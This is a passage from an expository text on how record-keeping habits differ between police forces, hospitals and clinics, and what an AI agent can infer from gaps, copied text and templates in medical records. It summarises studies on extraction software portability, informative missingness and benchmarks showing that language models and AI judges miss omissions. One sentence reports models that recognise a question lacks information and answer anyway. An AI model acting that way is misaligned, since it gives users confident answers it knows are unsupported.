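An auditor can sometimes find gaps in the records without the phone calls. Police officers also have to record each time they use force on someone, and an arrest usually counts as a use of force, so there should be at least as many of these records as arrests. HMICFRS's *Overall summary* of a later Manchester inspection applies this check. The police there recorded 33,567 uses of force in the year to March 2022, 108% more than the year before. The inspectors put the rise down mainly to better recording, but inferred from the number of arrests that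 at least 7,199 incidents were still missing. This check gives only a minimum for what is missing, but it takes little work, and other institutions could do something similar. A hospital, for example, could compare its diagnosis lists with its prescriptions.

Even a full audit can't find reports that left no trace, such as a complaint that an officer deals with on the street without writing anything down. In 2016 Greater Manchester Police told the inspectorate, HMIC, that 99.86% of the crime it recorded had come in through routes that could be audited. As HMIC points out, this doesn't mean that 99.86% of reported crime came in that way. The figure leaves out any reports that were never recorded.

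### What happens to a patient's diagnoses after a move

Hospitals have no recorded phone calls to check their records against, and examining every patient a second time would be expensive. In *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010) instead held the patients constant by following people who moved from one part of the country to another. They used billing records from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

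The researchers first divided the country's 306 hospital regions into five groups by how much Medicare spent on patients in their last six months of life. Earlier research had found that this spending reflects how intensively local doctors practise more than how ill the patients are. From a 20% sample of Medicare patients, they identified 255,264 who had moved between 2001 and 2003. They then removed those who died within three years, moved again, left traditional Medicare or got more than a tenth of their care away from home. For each of the remaining 51,914 people, they counted how many of nine serious chronic conditions appeared in the bills. A condition counted only if it was on a hospital discharge record or on two doctors' bills at least a week apart, which excludes many diagnoses that a doctor had only wanted to rule out.

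Some people who started out in the least intensive regions moved to another region of the same kind, and others moved to a more intensive one. In the year before the move, the two groups had similar numbers of recorded conditions, 0.59 and 0.55 per person. Over the following years, the number rose by 61.7% in the first group and by 100.8% in the second. Aging would explain some increase in both groups, but not why it was so much larger in the second. There is also little sign that people who moved to more intensive regions were sicker. Across the whole study, they had the same relative risk of death in the first year as people who moved to less intensive regions.

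Moves to less intensive regions had a less regular effect. Among people from the middle group of regions, recorded conditions rose by 65.4% after a move to a less intensive region and by 60.0% after a move to a similar one. One possible reason is that chronic diagnoses tend to stay on record after a move, because the new doctor sees them on the old chart or hears about them from the patient and continues to bill for them. If so, a patient's record reflects medical practice where they used to live as well as where they live now.

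The study does not isolate record-keeping, though, because testing also changed. Laboratory tests rose by 74.2% among people who left the least intensive regions for more intensive ones, but by only 23.7% among those who moved to a similar region. Doctors who test more find more disease, and Song and colleagues accept that at least some of the extra diagnoses were probably conditions nobody had noticed before. If W is whether the patient has the disease, P_s(R|W) depends on both whether anyone looked for it and whether anyone recorded it.

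Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues (2017), in *Adjusting Risk Adjustment*, applied the same idea to Medicare's risk score, which predicts a patient's costs from age, sex and past diagnoses. They looked at how patients' scores changed shortly before and after a move between regions, and estimated that local diagnostic practice accounts for half of the geographic variation in health, as measured by this score.

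They then calculated a correction for each region. The largest cut was 13%, for Miami, and the largest increase was 10%, for St. Paul, Minnesota. Patients in McAllen, Texas, looked 25% sicker than those in El Paso before the correction and 15% sicker after it. Recorded differences between regions were typically larger than the real ones, because regions with sicker patients also tended to diagnose more intensively.

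Corrections like these work for averages. An agent can use them to learn that Miami's patients are healthier as a group than their charts suggest, but not to identify which of one patient's diagnoses a doctor in St. Paul would have left out.

Wennberg (2013) corrected measures of recorded illness for the number of visits to doctors, because every visit is another chance to record a diagnosis. Patients often look sicker in regions where people see doctors more, so adjusting death rates for recorded illness makes mortality in those regions seem lower than it should. The corrected measures explained regional differences in mortality better than the uncorrected ones. This supports the idea that a diagnosis is less informative about a patient's health in places where doctors make many of them.

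### Where the differences come from in family practice

A region or a hospital is a large thing to hold responsible. Verheij and colleagues, whose example of blood pressure readings came up earlier, give a more detailed list for family practice. These are their 13 possible sources of bias:

| Source | How it can change the data |
|---|---|
| Payment rules | Doctors may code depression as "low mood". |
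| The family doctor's role | Where patients can go straight to a specialist, the specialist may hold the blood pressure reading. |
| Clinical guidelines | Doctors take more readings where a guideline calls for them every year. |
| Workload | Busy doctors measure less and write less. |
| Patients' access to their records | Doctors may write more selectively if the patient can read the result. |
| Sharing with other professionals | Doctors may hesitate to note heavy drinking if others will see it. |
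| Record software | Even officially certified packages differ in what doctors end up recording, for example about contraindications. |
| Coding systems | One common system has about 600 codes for symptoms and diagnoses. Others have many more, and doctors may use them less consistently. |
| Training | Doctors who don't know the software well put facts in free text or leave them out. |
| Extraction tools | Different tools may pull different data out of the records. |
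| Transfer to a new database | The database may be unable to take in every format and code. |
| Preparation of the dataset | Linking two sources may leave only the people who appear in both. |
| Method of analysis | Researchers have reached different results from the same data. |

The first four affect whether there is anything to record. Verheij and colleagues insist that such differences reflect real differences in medical practice, not faults in the data. The extra tests that the Medicare results show in intensive regions belong with these four. A doctor's reluctance to write down a suspected depression comes later, when there is already something to record, and better record-keeping could fix only this kind of difference.

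The last few rows are about researchers who work with exported data, but an agent relies on similar steps. Its search tool extracts the data, and other software prepares it by fitting the results into the agent's context window.

The list doesn't rank the 13 sources, and Verheij and colleagues say that very little is known about the size or even the direction of their effects. Someone moving an agent from one practice to another could use the list to check for each source, but not to predict how much worse the agent will do.

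### Two hospitals describe the same illness

Comparing similar patients at different sites is usually easier than following the same patients between sites. Ferraro, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability*, studied emergency department notes from two large American health systems, Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. They took 200 test notes from each system, all for patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, half of whom at each system were under six years old. Trained nurses marked every mention of 70 findings, such as cough or fever, and labeled each finding as present or absent.

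Notes in the two systems used significantly different words for 49 of the 70 findings. When a child was struggling to breathe, one note might mention "using his accessory muscles for respiration", while another described retractions, the pulling in of skin around the ribs. The findings also appeared at different rates in the two systems. Ferraro and colleagues could not tell whether doctors wrote down different things or patients had different symptoms, because a laboratory test can confirm that patients have the same virus but not that they are equally ill.

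Researchers made a similar comparison of asthma notes at Mayo Clinic and Sanford Children's Hospital, using the notes of 298 children from a birth cohort at each. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two sets of notes was 0.669 for words, 0.944 for topics and 0.971 for asthma-related concepts. The staff evidently wrote about much the same things in different words. The types of note that contained most of the asthma information also differed between the two sites.

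The high scores for topics and concepts are encouraging for software that can recognize the same meaning in different wording, but they compare the two hospitals' notes only with each other, not with the children's actual symptoms. If doctors at both hospitals had failed to write down mild wheezing, the scores would have been just as high.

Records also differ in more than vocabulary. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* examined how institutions record whether patients can wash, dress and otherwise look after themselves. It found that two institutions relied heavily on standard assessment instruments, though in quite different ways, while a third had no such entries. A program that looked for scores from these instruments would find many in the first two and none in the third, however many patients there needed help.

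### Swapping the software

Before language models, hospitals that wanted facts from free-text notes often used programs that searched for patterns chosen by a programmer. Researchers still develop such programs, and tests of how well they work when moved between hospitals show in detail what can go wrong.

In the influenza study, each health system had its own team build such a program. The teams used the same underlying tool but were not allowed to talk to each other. Each had 200 local notes, 80 of them already marked up. Ferraro and colleagues then ran both programs on both sets of test notes. Recall is the share of the marked findings that a program found, and precision is the share of its reported findings that were right. The last two columns show how well a statistical model could use the program's output to identify influenza patients in a separate year of emergency visits. Each value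 is the chance that the model ranks a random influenza patient above a random patient without influenza, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Notes | Program | Recall | Precision | Influenza against everything else | Influenza against similar illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Utah | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.932 | 0.698 |
| Utah | Pittsburgh | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.936 | 0.748 |
| Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.954 | 0.766 |
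| Pittsburgh | Utah | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.843 | 0.654 |

The Pittsburgh program did about as well in Utah as the local program, and was better at telling influenza from similar illnesses. The Utah program did badly in Pittsburgh, where it identified only 53% of the findings.

The main reason was a difference in section headings. The Utah programmers had noticed that headings help to make sense of the text that follows, so they wrote rules for about 150 variants of the headings in their own notes. The program recognised none of the 15 types of heading in the Pittsburgh notes and therefore skipped large stretches of relevant text. Its rules also tended to require particular words around a finding, while many of the Pittsburgh rules looked only for the finding itself.

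The problem might have gone unnoticed, because in Pittsburgh the Utah program was right about 80% of the findings it reported (see the precision column), the same share as the local program. Someone who spot-checked its output would have concluded that it was working normally. To discover the problem, they would have had to read whole notes and look for missing findings. An agent that links each claim to its source has the same limitation, because the links let a user check what the agent found but not what it overlooked.

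The asthma software had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.937 at Mayo Clinic, where researchers had developed the software. It scored 0.813 on its first run at Sanford and 0.908 after researchers adapted it to the local notes, which recovered about three-quarters of the loss.

Moving the program to Sanford, a hospital in another state, took local work. *Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* describes how researchers reviewed the charts of 595 Sanford children by hand and used about half of them to train the program. Of the children the program identified as having asthma, 89% did have it, and 97% of those it identified as not having asthma did not. A later review by the Mayo group, *Early Identification of Childhood Asthma*, cites these results as evidence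 that the software is portable. This is fair if "portable" means that a program works after someone has adapted it. A hospital that installed it without reviewing any charts should not have counted on those figures.

*Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* tested programs of this kind across eMERGE, an American research network. Performance can vary between sites because hospitals name their documents and structure their notes differently. A shared naming scheme would help, but according to the study it is impractical for now because it would be costly and hard to change later. Hospitals that agreed on names would still have their own templates within the notes.

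Researchers still publish programs that they have tried in only one place. *Application of a natural language processing algorithm to early asthma ascertainment*, from November 2025, used patients from a single county in Minnesota to test a program that identifies asthma in adults. The study lists the single county among its limitations.

### What language models change

Language models should cope much better with the differences that the Utah program couldn't handle. They don't need a programmer to list 150 headings, and they have been trained on enough medical text to recognize that "using accessory muscles" and "retractions" both describe a child who is having trouble breathing. At Mayo and Sanford the words differed far more than the concepts did, and a model that recognizes paraphrase should help most in that situation. This is an inference from how the older programs failed. A direct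 test would repeat the Utah and Pittsburgh swap with two agents, each set up by its own hospital.

Such a swap would have to include the search tools, because an agent can interpret only the notes it retrieves. If its developers told it to look for asthma in the types of note that Mayo uses, it might never open the right ones at Sanford. The Utah program failed because it didn't recognise a heading. An agent could fail in the same way if its search tool didn't recognise a document's name, and the model's skill with language wouldn't help.

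Easy installation creates a risk that nobody will check how well the software works locally. The older software worked poorly in a new hospital until somebody had reviewed several hundred local charts, and that review also showed how poorly it worked. A language model can give plausible answers on the first day. If the hospital therefore skips the review, it will have no figure like the 0.813 that the asthma researchers took as a warning.

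There is also a limit to what any improvement in reading can achieve. Leaving false entries aside, the chance that an agent finds a symptom in a patient who has it is

P(found | symptom) = P(written down | symptom) × P(found | written down)

Tests of extraction software and the published error rates for chart summaries measure only the second factor. Suppose an agent finds 95% of the symptoms in the notes at two hospitals. Staff at the first write down 90% of the symptoms their patients have, and staff at the second write down 60%. The agent therefore detects about 86% of patients' symptoms at the first hospital and 57% at the second. Because it scores 95% at both, an evaluator would say that it transfers perfectly.

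A better model could raise the 95% to 100%, which would bring the two hospitals to 90% and 60%. The gap between them would widen slightly, and all of it would come from differences in what their staff had written.

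## What can an agent infer when something is not recorded?

At the second of those hospitals, the notes leave out 43% of the symptoms that patients have. They also don't record when a symptom is absent, so an agent can't tell from the notes alone whether a patient has an unrecorded symptom. Whether the agent should answer "no" or "unknown" depends on why the entry is missing.

| Reason for the blank | Example |
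|---|---|
| The thing is absent | The chart lists no diabetes because the patient doesn't have it. |
| Nobody asked | The doctor never raised the subject of drinking. |
| Nobody measured | The doctor thought the patient's heart risk too low for a cholesterol test. |
| Another system has the entry | The patient got a vaccine at a pharmacy. |
| Staff thought it too obvious to write | The note on Mr Wood's two antibiotics never mentions his fever. |

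How common each reason for a missing entry is depends on the site. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional American health provider whose records showed a COVID-19 vaccination for 40.5% of 121,329 adults who had been tested for the virus. Between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many of the tested patients had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium, without the provider being told. If these patients were like other adults in the region, between 59% and 84% of those without an entry were vaccinated, so an agent that took a missing entry to mean "unvaccinated" would have been wrong about most of them. Adding a question about vaccination to the intake form would have quickly changed the records, even if patients' health stayed the same.

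In a Singapore dental registry, by contrast, a blank suggests a healthy tooth, though not reliably. According to *Data Resource Profile*, staff record about 91 of 192 possible measurements around a patient's teeth at each visit, and they favour the places where they suspect disease. When researchers counted disease from the recorded measurements alone, they substantially underestimated it, especially the milder cases.

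### One blank, two sites

A condition affects 10% of patients at each of two new invented sites, again called A and B. Staff at both sites never record it for patients who don't have it. Staff at A record it for 95% of the patients who have it, and staff at B for 50%.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition, with an entry | 95 | 50 |
| Have the condition, no entry | 5 | 50 |
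| Don't have the condition, no entry | 900 | 900 |
| Chance of the condition if there is no entry | 5 in 905 (0.6%) | 50 in 950 (5.3%) |

If p is the share of patients who have the condition and r_s is the share of true cases that staff at site s record, then

P_s(condition | no entry) = p(1 − r_s) / (1 − p·r_s)

The numerator is the share of patients who have the condition but no entry, and the denominator is the share of all patients with no entry. Before giving a drug that is dangerous for people with the condition, a doctor might accept a 0.6% chance that the patient has it but want to check again at 5.3%.

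An entry means the same thing at both sites, because staff never make one falsely. Spot checks of what the agent reports would therefore not reveal the difference, as they would not have with the Utah program in Pittsburgh. Overall accuracy would not reveal much either. An agent that reads every blank as "no" is correct for 99.5% of patients at A and 95% at B. Both figures are high, but at B the agent misses half of the people with the condition.

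Real recording rates can be far below 50%. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* collects studies that compared what family doctors had recognised or recorded with the results of separate psychiatric assessments. In a Dutch study, the records contained some sign of anxiety, such as a code, a prescription or a mention in the text, for 16.5% of the patients who had it. In a Catalan study, codes in the record identified 32.0%. These studies defined a recorded case differently, so recording practice alone doesn't explain the gap. If anxiety affected 10% of patients and there were no false entries, a blank would lower a patient's chance of having anxiety only to 8.5% at the Dutch rate and 7.0% at the Catalan rate, so an agent would learn little from it.

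Recording an explicit "no" would make blanks much easier to interpret. Suppose the gaps at A and B arise because A asks only 95% of patients about the condition and B asks only half. Both choose whom to ask without regard to the condition, and patients answer correctly. If staff write down only the positive answers, the result is the table above. If they also write down the negative ones, a blank means that nobody asked. B still has ten times as many blanks as A, but at both sites the chance of the condition is 10% for a patient with a blank and zero for a patient with a "no".

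Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a dataset marks which values are missing, and the gaps are random or depend only on facts that are always recorded, then the best prediction from a given marked record is the same at every site with the same underlying patients. Coded health records seldom meet the first condition. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* points out that these records rarely state that somebody looked for a disease and didn't find it. It distinguishes a "strong no", which rests on good information, from a "weak no", which rests on little. Most blanks an agent finds in a diagnosis list amount to a weak no.

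### When is a blank evidence?

A missing record is sometimes a clue in itself. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a family doctor who sees no need to test a patient's cholesterol. That patient probably has a better outlook than one the doctor did test, whatever the result.

This is called informative missingness. Let Y be what the agent wants to know, X_obs the values on record, and M the list of which items have a value and which don't. Missingness is informative if

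P(Y | X_obs, M) ≠ P(Y | X_obs)

Missingness is informative when knowing which items are blank changes the prediction, even after accounting for everything that was recorded. At the sites that choose whom to ask at random and record the answer either way, missingness is uninformative because a blank leaves the chance at 10%. It becomes informative if staff ask mainly the patients they are worried about.

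Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) give the largest demonstration in *Biases in electronic health record data*. They took the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, and checked which patients the records showed as still alive three years after that year ended. They then examined 272 common laboratory tests one at a time.

Their first experiment used only whether a patient had had a test, not its result, along with age, sex and race. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), having had the test was significantly associated with survival, even after a correction for the number of tests. For 211 of these, patients without the test were more likely to survive, as one would expect if doctors test people who seem ill. For the other 22, patients without the test were more likely to die. These included cholesterol and other tests that doctors order at routine check-ups,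 so a patient without them may be someone who doesn't go for check-ups.

The second experiment compared the result of a test with its timing. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one. Doctors don't usually order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well. The interval between tests showed the same pattern. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, but 97.4% for those with a low count who hadn't had the test for at least a year.

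For 174 of the tests, the result, the timing or both improved a prediction based on age, sex and race. For 118 of those (68%), the timing was a better predictor than the result.

The models were deliberately simple, using one test at a time and no diagnoses or drugs, so timing would probably matter less to an agent that had the whole chart. Part of the effect comes from where patients were, since most early-morning tests are done on people already in hospital. An agent can use this information only if it gets the order times and knows which tests nobody ordered. Software that passes on only a list of results removes much of this information.

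### Do language models use the gaps?

Statisticians have long given their models an extra variable that marks each missing value. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) tested whether language models can also make use of gaps. The models estimated the risk of death in hospital for 500 patients admitted as emergencies to a coronary care unit, using each patient's laboratory results from the first 48 hours. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. Gaps should help with this task because doctors order some tests selectively. For example, they usually reserve arterial blood gas tests for patients with serious breathing trouble. A simple statistical model improved when the researchers included which tests were missing in its input.

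The prompts varied in three ways. Each prompt either left out missing tests or listed them as "Not measured". It gave either no guidance on these gaps, an instruction to work out whether they might be informative, or an explanation of what they mean, for instance that doctors may skip a test because the patient is stable. It also included 0, 20 or 50 worked examples, each consisting of another patient's results and whether that patient died.

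The table shows log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model assigned to what happened. Lower is better, and a model that always assigned 50% would score 0.693. The four models are from the Qwen-3 family and have 4 to 32 billion parameters.

| Prompt | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests left out | 1.069 | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.595 |
| Missing tests listed as "Not measured" | 1.047 | 0.633 | 0.534 | 0.572 |
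| Instruction to work out what gaps mean | 0.878 | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
| Explanation of what gaps mean | 0.836 | 0.507 | 0.426 | 0.489 |
| "Not measured" and 50 examples | 0.602 | 0.613 | 0.549 | 0.563 |
| Explanation and 20 examples | 0.500 | 0.624 | 0.588 | 0.508 |
| Explanation and 50 examples | 0.391 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.477 |

Marking the gaps made almost no difference on average. It changed the estimates for individual patients, but made them worse about as often as it made them better. Asking the models to work out what the gaps meant helped the smallest model but made the two largest worse, because they tended to raise their risk estimates. Explaining what the gaps meant helped all four models.

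Worked examples helped the smallest model enormously, and with 50 examples and the explanation it had the best score in the table. But the 14B model did worse when examples were added to the explanation. Kobayashi and colleagues traced the worse score to overconfidence. After seeing examples of patients who had died, the models became nearly certain that other patients with similarly bad results would die, and some of those patients survived. Log loss penalizes such errors heavily. Predicting a 60% risk of death for a patient who survives gives a loss of 0.9, while predicting a 99% risk gives a loss of 4.6.

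The instruction may have worked for another reason. If the models generally overestimated the risk of death, telling them that missing tests are a good sign would lower their estimates and improve their scores, even if they paid little attention to which tests were missing. One could check this by giving the same instruction about patients with no missing tests. The models are also small by current standards, and a stronger one might need less explanation.

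But no model can work out from general knowledge why a particular unit skips tests. Assuming that doctors skip tests for stable patients helped here, but it would be harmful in a unit that skips them because its laboratory closes at night.

### Noticing that something is missing

An agent has to notice a gap before it can interpret it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple task. A model was given a document and a copy with roughly a tenth of the lines removed, and had to list the missing lines, which a short conventional program could do perfectly. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from GitHub.

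The best of the 14 language models averaged an F-score of 71.2% at finding missing lines, and none exceeded 40.0% on pull requests. Three of the models also took a reversed version of the test, with lines from Harry Potter inserted into poems and pull requests. They found about 99.5% of the insertions in the poems and scored at least 86.2% on the pull requests. Oddly, models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is the usual situation in a good record.

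Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each piece of text to other pieces. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one, because the deleted line is no longer in the text. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F-score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its F-score on pull requests rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where to look, which makes the task easier for any reader.

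The models in this study date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But on a related task with images, the problem persisted into 2026. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) showed nine deployed models pictures from which an essential part of an object had been removed, and asked about that part. The models answered correctly for 94.2% to 99.8% of the original pictures but only 39.6% to 70.1% of the edited ones, while human annotators got 97.6% of the edited ones right. In most of the models' mistakes, they reported the missing part as clearly visible.

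Markers helped a lot in AbsenceBench, where a model only had to find the gap. They hardly helped with the coronary patients, because the models also had to know what the gap meant, and "Not measured" gives no reason for the missing measurement. An agent has to both find gaps and interpret them. Even then, it may not act on what it notices. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models sometimes recognise that a question lacks necessary information and then answer it anyway.

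AbsenceBench is also easier than reading a patient's chart in one important way, because the model has the complete original to compare with, which nobody has for a chart.

### AI judges that overlook omissions

Developers often check an AI system's output with an AI judge, a second language model that looks for mistakes. These checks matter for clinics that use AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. In three published audits, 54% to 86.3% of the errors in such notes were omissions.

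Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well AI judges find errors in medical notes. They first considered using doctors' own notes as the answer key, but all 98 notes they checked differed from their transcripts in at least one way that mattered. Notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one public collection and 7.1 in another. So they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and built 500 pairs, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. In 298 copies a fact is missing, and in the other 202 something has been added or altered.

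Eight simple judge designs rated a copy below the correct note 79% to 94% of the time when the copy had an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was missing one. These figures count ties as half, and chance would give 50%. In practice a judge sees one note with no correct version beside it, and none of the eight was usable in that setting. With an acceptable number of false alarms, the best scored design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones.

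Four changes did little to improve the judge's ability to tell good notes from bad ones: asking it explicitly about completeness, changing the answer format, averaging eight attempts, and letting software rewrite the prompt. They mostly changed how often it flagged a problem. More room to reason helped, raising one judge's score on the paired test from 57% to 67%.

Fox and colleagues offer the same explanation as AbsenceBench, which is that a judge can't point to a missing sentence the way it can point to a false one. Markers don't help here, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, which always gave it something definite to look for.

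| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary scored judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps: list the facts, grade them, check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The better method still misses almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both methods nearly always fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. The first caught none of 57 such cases and the second caught four. This is arguably the least harmful kind of omission, though a doctor who reads only the examination section would still miss the finding.

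Fox works for Composo, a company that runs AI judges of this kind, and most of the results come from one family of models. A second family had the same weakness, though one of its ordinary judges did better, catching about 20% of notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate below 4%. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) supports the main finding on a different task, in which AI judges had to separate complete from incomplete chatbot answers to medical questions. On one of its two datasets, the best judge barely beat chance. Doctors also miss many errors. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, but they did about as well on omissions as on other errors.

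Both methods also flagged a larger share of notes without a known omission when tested on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. That share rose to 22.4% for the separate steps and 44.2% for the single prompt, so a clinic using either method with its original settings would have received too many warnings. Real notes leave out more than the carefully corrected ones did. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

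An agent reading a chart could also use a list of expected items, but it has no transcript to build one from. It would have to base the list on what charts at that site normally contain. Only 5% of the allergy entries on one Chicago doctor's list describe the reaction, so a missing description there is unremarkable. It would be more noteworthy on a list where half the entries have one.

### Why a pattern learned at one site misleads at another

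A system that has learned to draw inferences from gaps in records depends on the habits that produced those gaps. Agniel and colleagues say that a survival model based on the timing of tests might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. If another hospital took blood from every inpatient at 4 am, a model could infer from the hour only that someone was an inpatient.

Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients to show how much this can matter. Each patient had one risk factor that doctors could measure and one that nobody could. Doctors had skipped the measurement for about half of the patients, mostly those at low risk. Groenwold trained one model that used the missing measurements as information and another that replaced them with estimates, then tested both on new patients. The numbers are again the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it.

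| Gaps among the new patients | Model that uses the gaps | Model that fills them in |
|---|---|---|
| Same reasons as before | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Random | 0.541 | 0.663 |
| None | 0.663 | 0.663 |

When doctors kept their old habits of choosing whom to measure, the model that used the gaps in the records did better than it could have with complete data, because the doctors' choices reflected a factor that nobody could measure. When the gaps became random, the model did little better than chance. When doctors measured everyone, it ranked patients adequately but overestimated their risk by about ten percentage points on average, because it had learned that doctors measure the patients they are worried about.

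A system can even do worse than if it had ignored the records altogether. Zhou and colleagues prove this with a general example, which becomes easier to follow with some numbers and a medical story. Let S be how ill a patient is on arrival, T how much treatment they get, and Y how badly they do afterwards, all measured from the average. Illness makes things worse, treatment makes them better, and sicker patients get more of it:

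T = 3S + e₁

Y = 3S − T + e₂

S, e₁ and e₂ are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Substituting the first line into the second gives Y = e₂ − e₁, which has a variance of 2, so predicting the average for every patient gives a mean squared error of 2. A model trained at a site that records both S and T learns to predict 3S − T, which reduces the error to 1. Suppose the model is then used at a site that never records S, where the software treats the blank as zero. It now predicts −T, which means very good outcomes for heavily treated patients. Its error for each patient is Y + T = 3S + e₂, so its mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, five times that of predicting the average. A language model would make the same kind of mistake if it took a record with no comment on severity to mean that the patient had not been very ill.

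Hospitals differ in whether the gaps in their records are random. *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* ran the same algorithm at two American health systems to find patients who should see a specialist about inherited cancer. At UHealth, the gaps in patients' family histories appeared to be random and did not affect which patients the algorithm selected. At NYU Langone, the gaps followed a pattern. Older patients, for example, were more likely to qualify when researchers excluded incomplete records than when they estimated the missing information. Someone who tested the algorithm only at UHealth could reasonably have concluded that incomplete histories don't matter.

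Testing and recording habits also change within a hospital. In a study of bloodstream infections, *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) found that marking missing values generally worked better than filling them in. It warns that marking could stop working if managers started judging nurses by whether they had ticked a box for each routine check. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) looked at patients admitted on weekdays and at weekends, when hospitals test differently. A model became more robust to this difference when it also had to predict which tests doctors would order and when. This is some evidence that a system can learn how a site produces its records as well as what they contain.

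Zhou and colleagues also show how to adjust a simple model for a new site, without knowing the truth about anyone there, by comparing how often each item is recorded at the two sites. This works only if the two sites' patients are alike and the omissions are random. Otherwise the counts, like the two police forces' assault totals, have more than one possible explanation. Site B's 50 entries per 1,000 patients could also come from staff who record 95% of cases of a condition that only 5.3% of patients have. A patient without an entry would then have a 0.3% chance of having the condition, not 5.3%.

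## How far can an agent trust text that is copied, templated or written for billing?

An agent can learn very little from some entries. If "lungs clear" appears in a chart on ten consecutive days, a doctor may have listened to the patient's chest every day, or listened once and copied the words for the next nine days. Or the words may have already been on the form and nobody listened.

### Where the words in a note come from

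Staff type or dictate some parts of a note and copy others from their own or a colleague's earlier notes. They also insert templates, which are blocks of standard text that may already contain normal examination findings for the doctor to correct if needed. The software fills in other parts, such as the latest laboratory results.

Epic, the record software that serves more than half of American acute-care hospital beds, logs whether each character in a note was typed, copied or imported. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used the log to study 23,630 inpatient progress notes (daily updates on a patient) from eight months of 2016. Staff had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%, according to AMA's *Copy, paste, repeat*. The study's conference abstract, *How original characterizing the source of text in progress notes*, gives slightly different shares,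 with 50% copied and 33% imported. Later papers often call the imported share "templated", but the abstract defines it as template text plus values that the software fills in, such as laboratory results and vital signs. An agent should treat the two very differently, because an imported potassium level is a measurement, while a default finding in a template may not be.

Two studies at Oregon Health & Science University, which also uses Epic, show how much the mix can vary within one institution. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) covered outpatient visits in 46 specialties. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) covered one intensive care unit, where residents (doctors in training) write most of the notes and attendings (senior doctors) write shorter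 ones.

| Notes | Typed | Copied | Templated or imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, inpatients, 2016 | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Oregon, outpatients, 2018 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| Oregon, intensive care residents, 2017–22 | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Oregon, intensive care attendings, 2017–22 | 26% | 17% | 57% |

The share of copied text in the residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, but it can be much lower elsewhere. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 2.3 million inpatient notes in which staff had copied 19% of the content.

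Notes have also become more repetitive. Rule and colleagues compared about a million notes with the same author's previous note on the same patient. The median share of identical text rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, and the median note grew from 401 words to 642. Staff had copied far less text than these percentages imply, because a doctor who inserts the same template at every visit also produces identical text.

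Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a Pennsylvania health system, for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. These accounted for 50.1% of all words. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but some of that rise is probably due to the method, because the collection starts in January 2015 and a sentence copied from a 2014 note counted as new. The Oregon comparison doesn't have this problem, because it included only notes with an earlier note to compare against.

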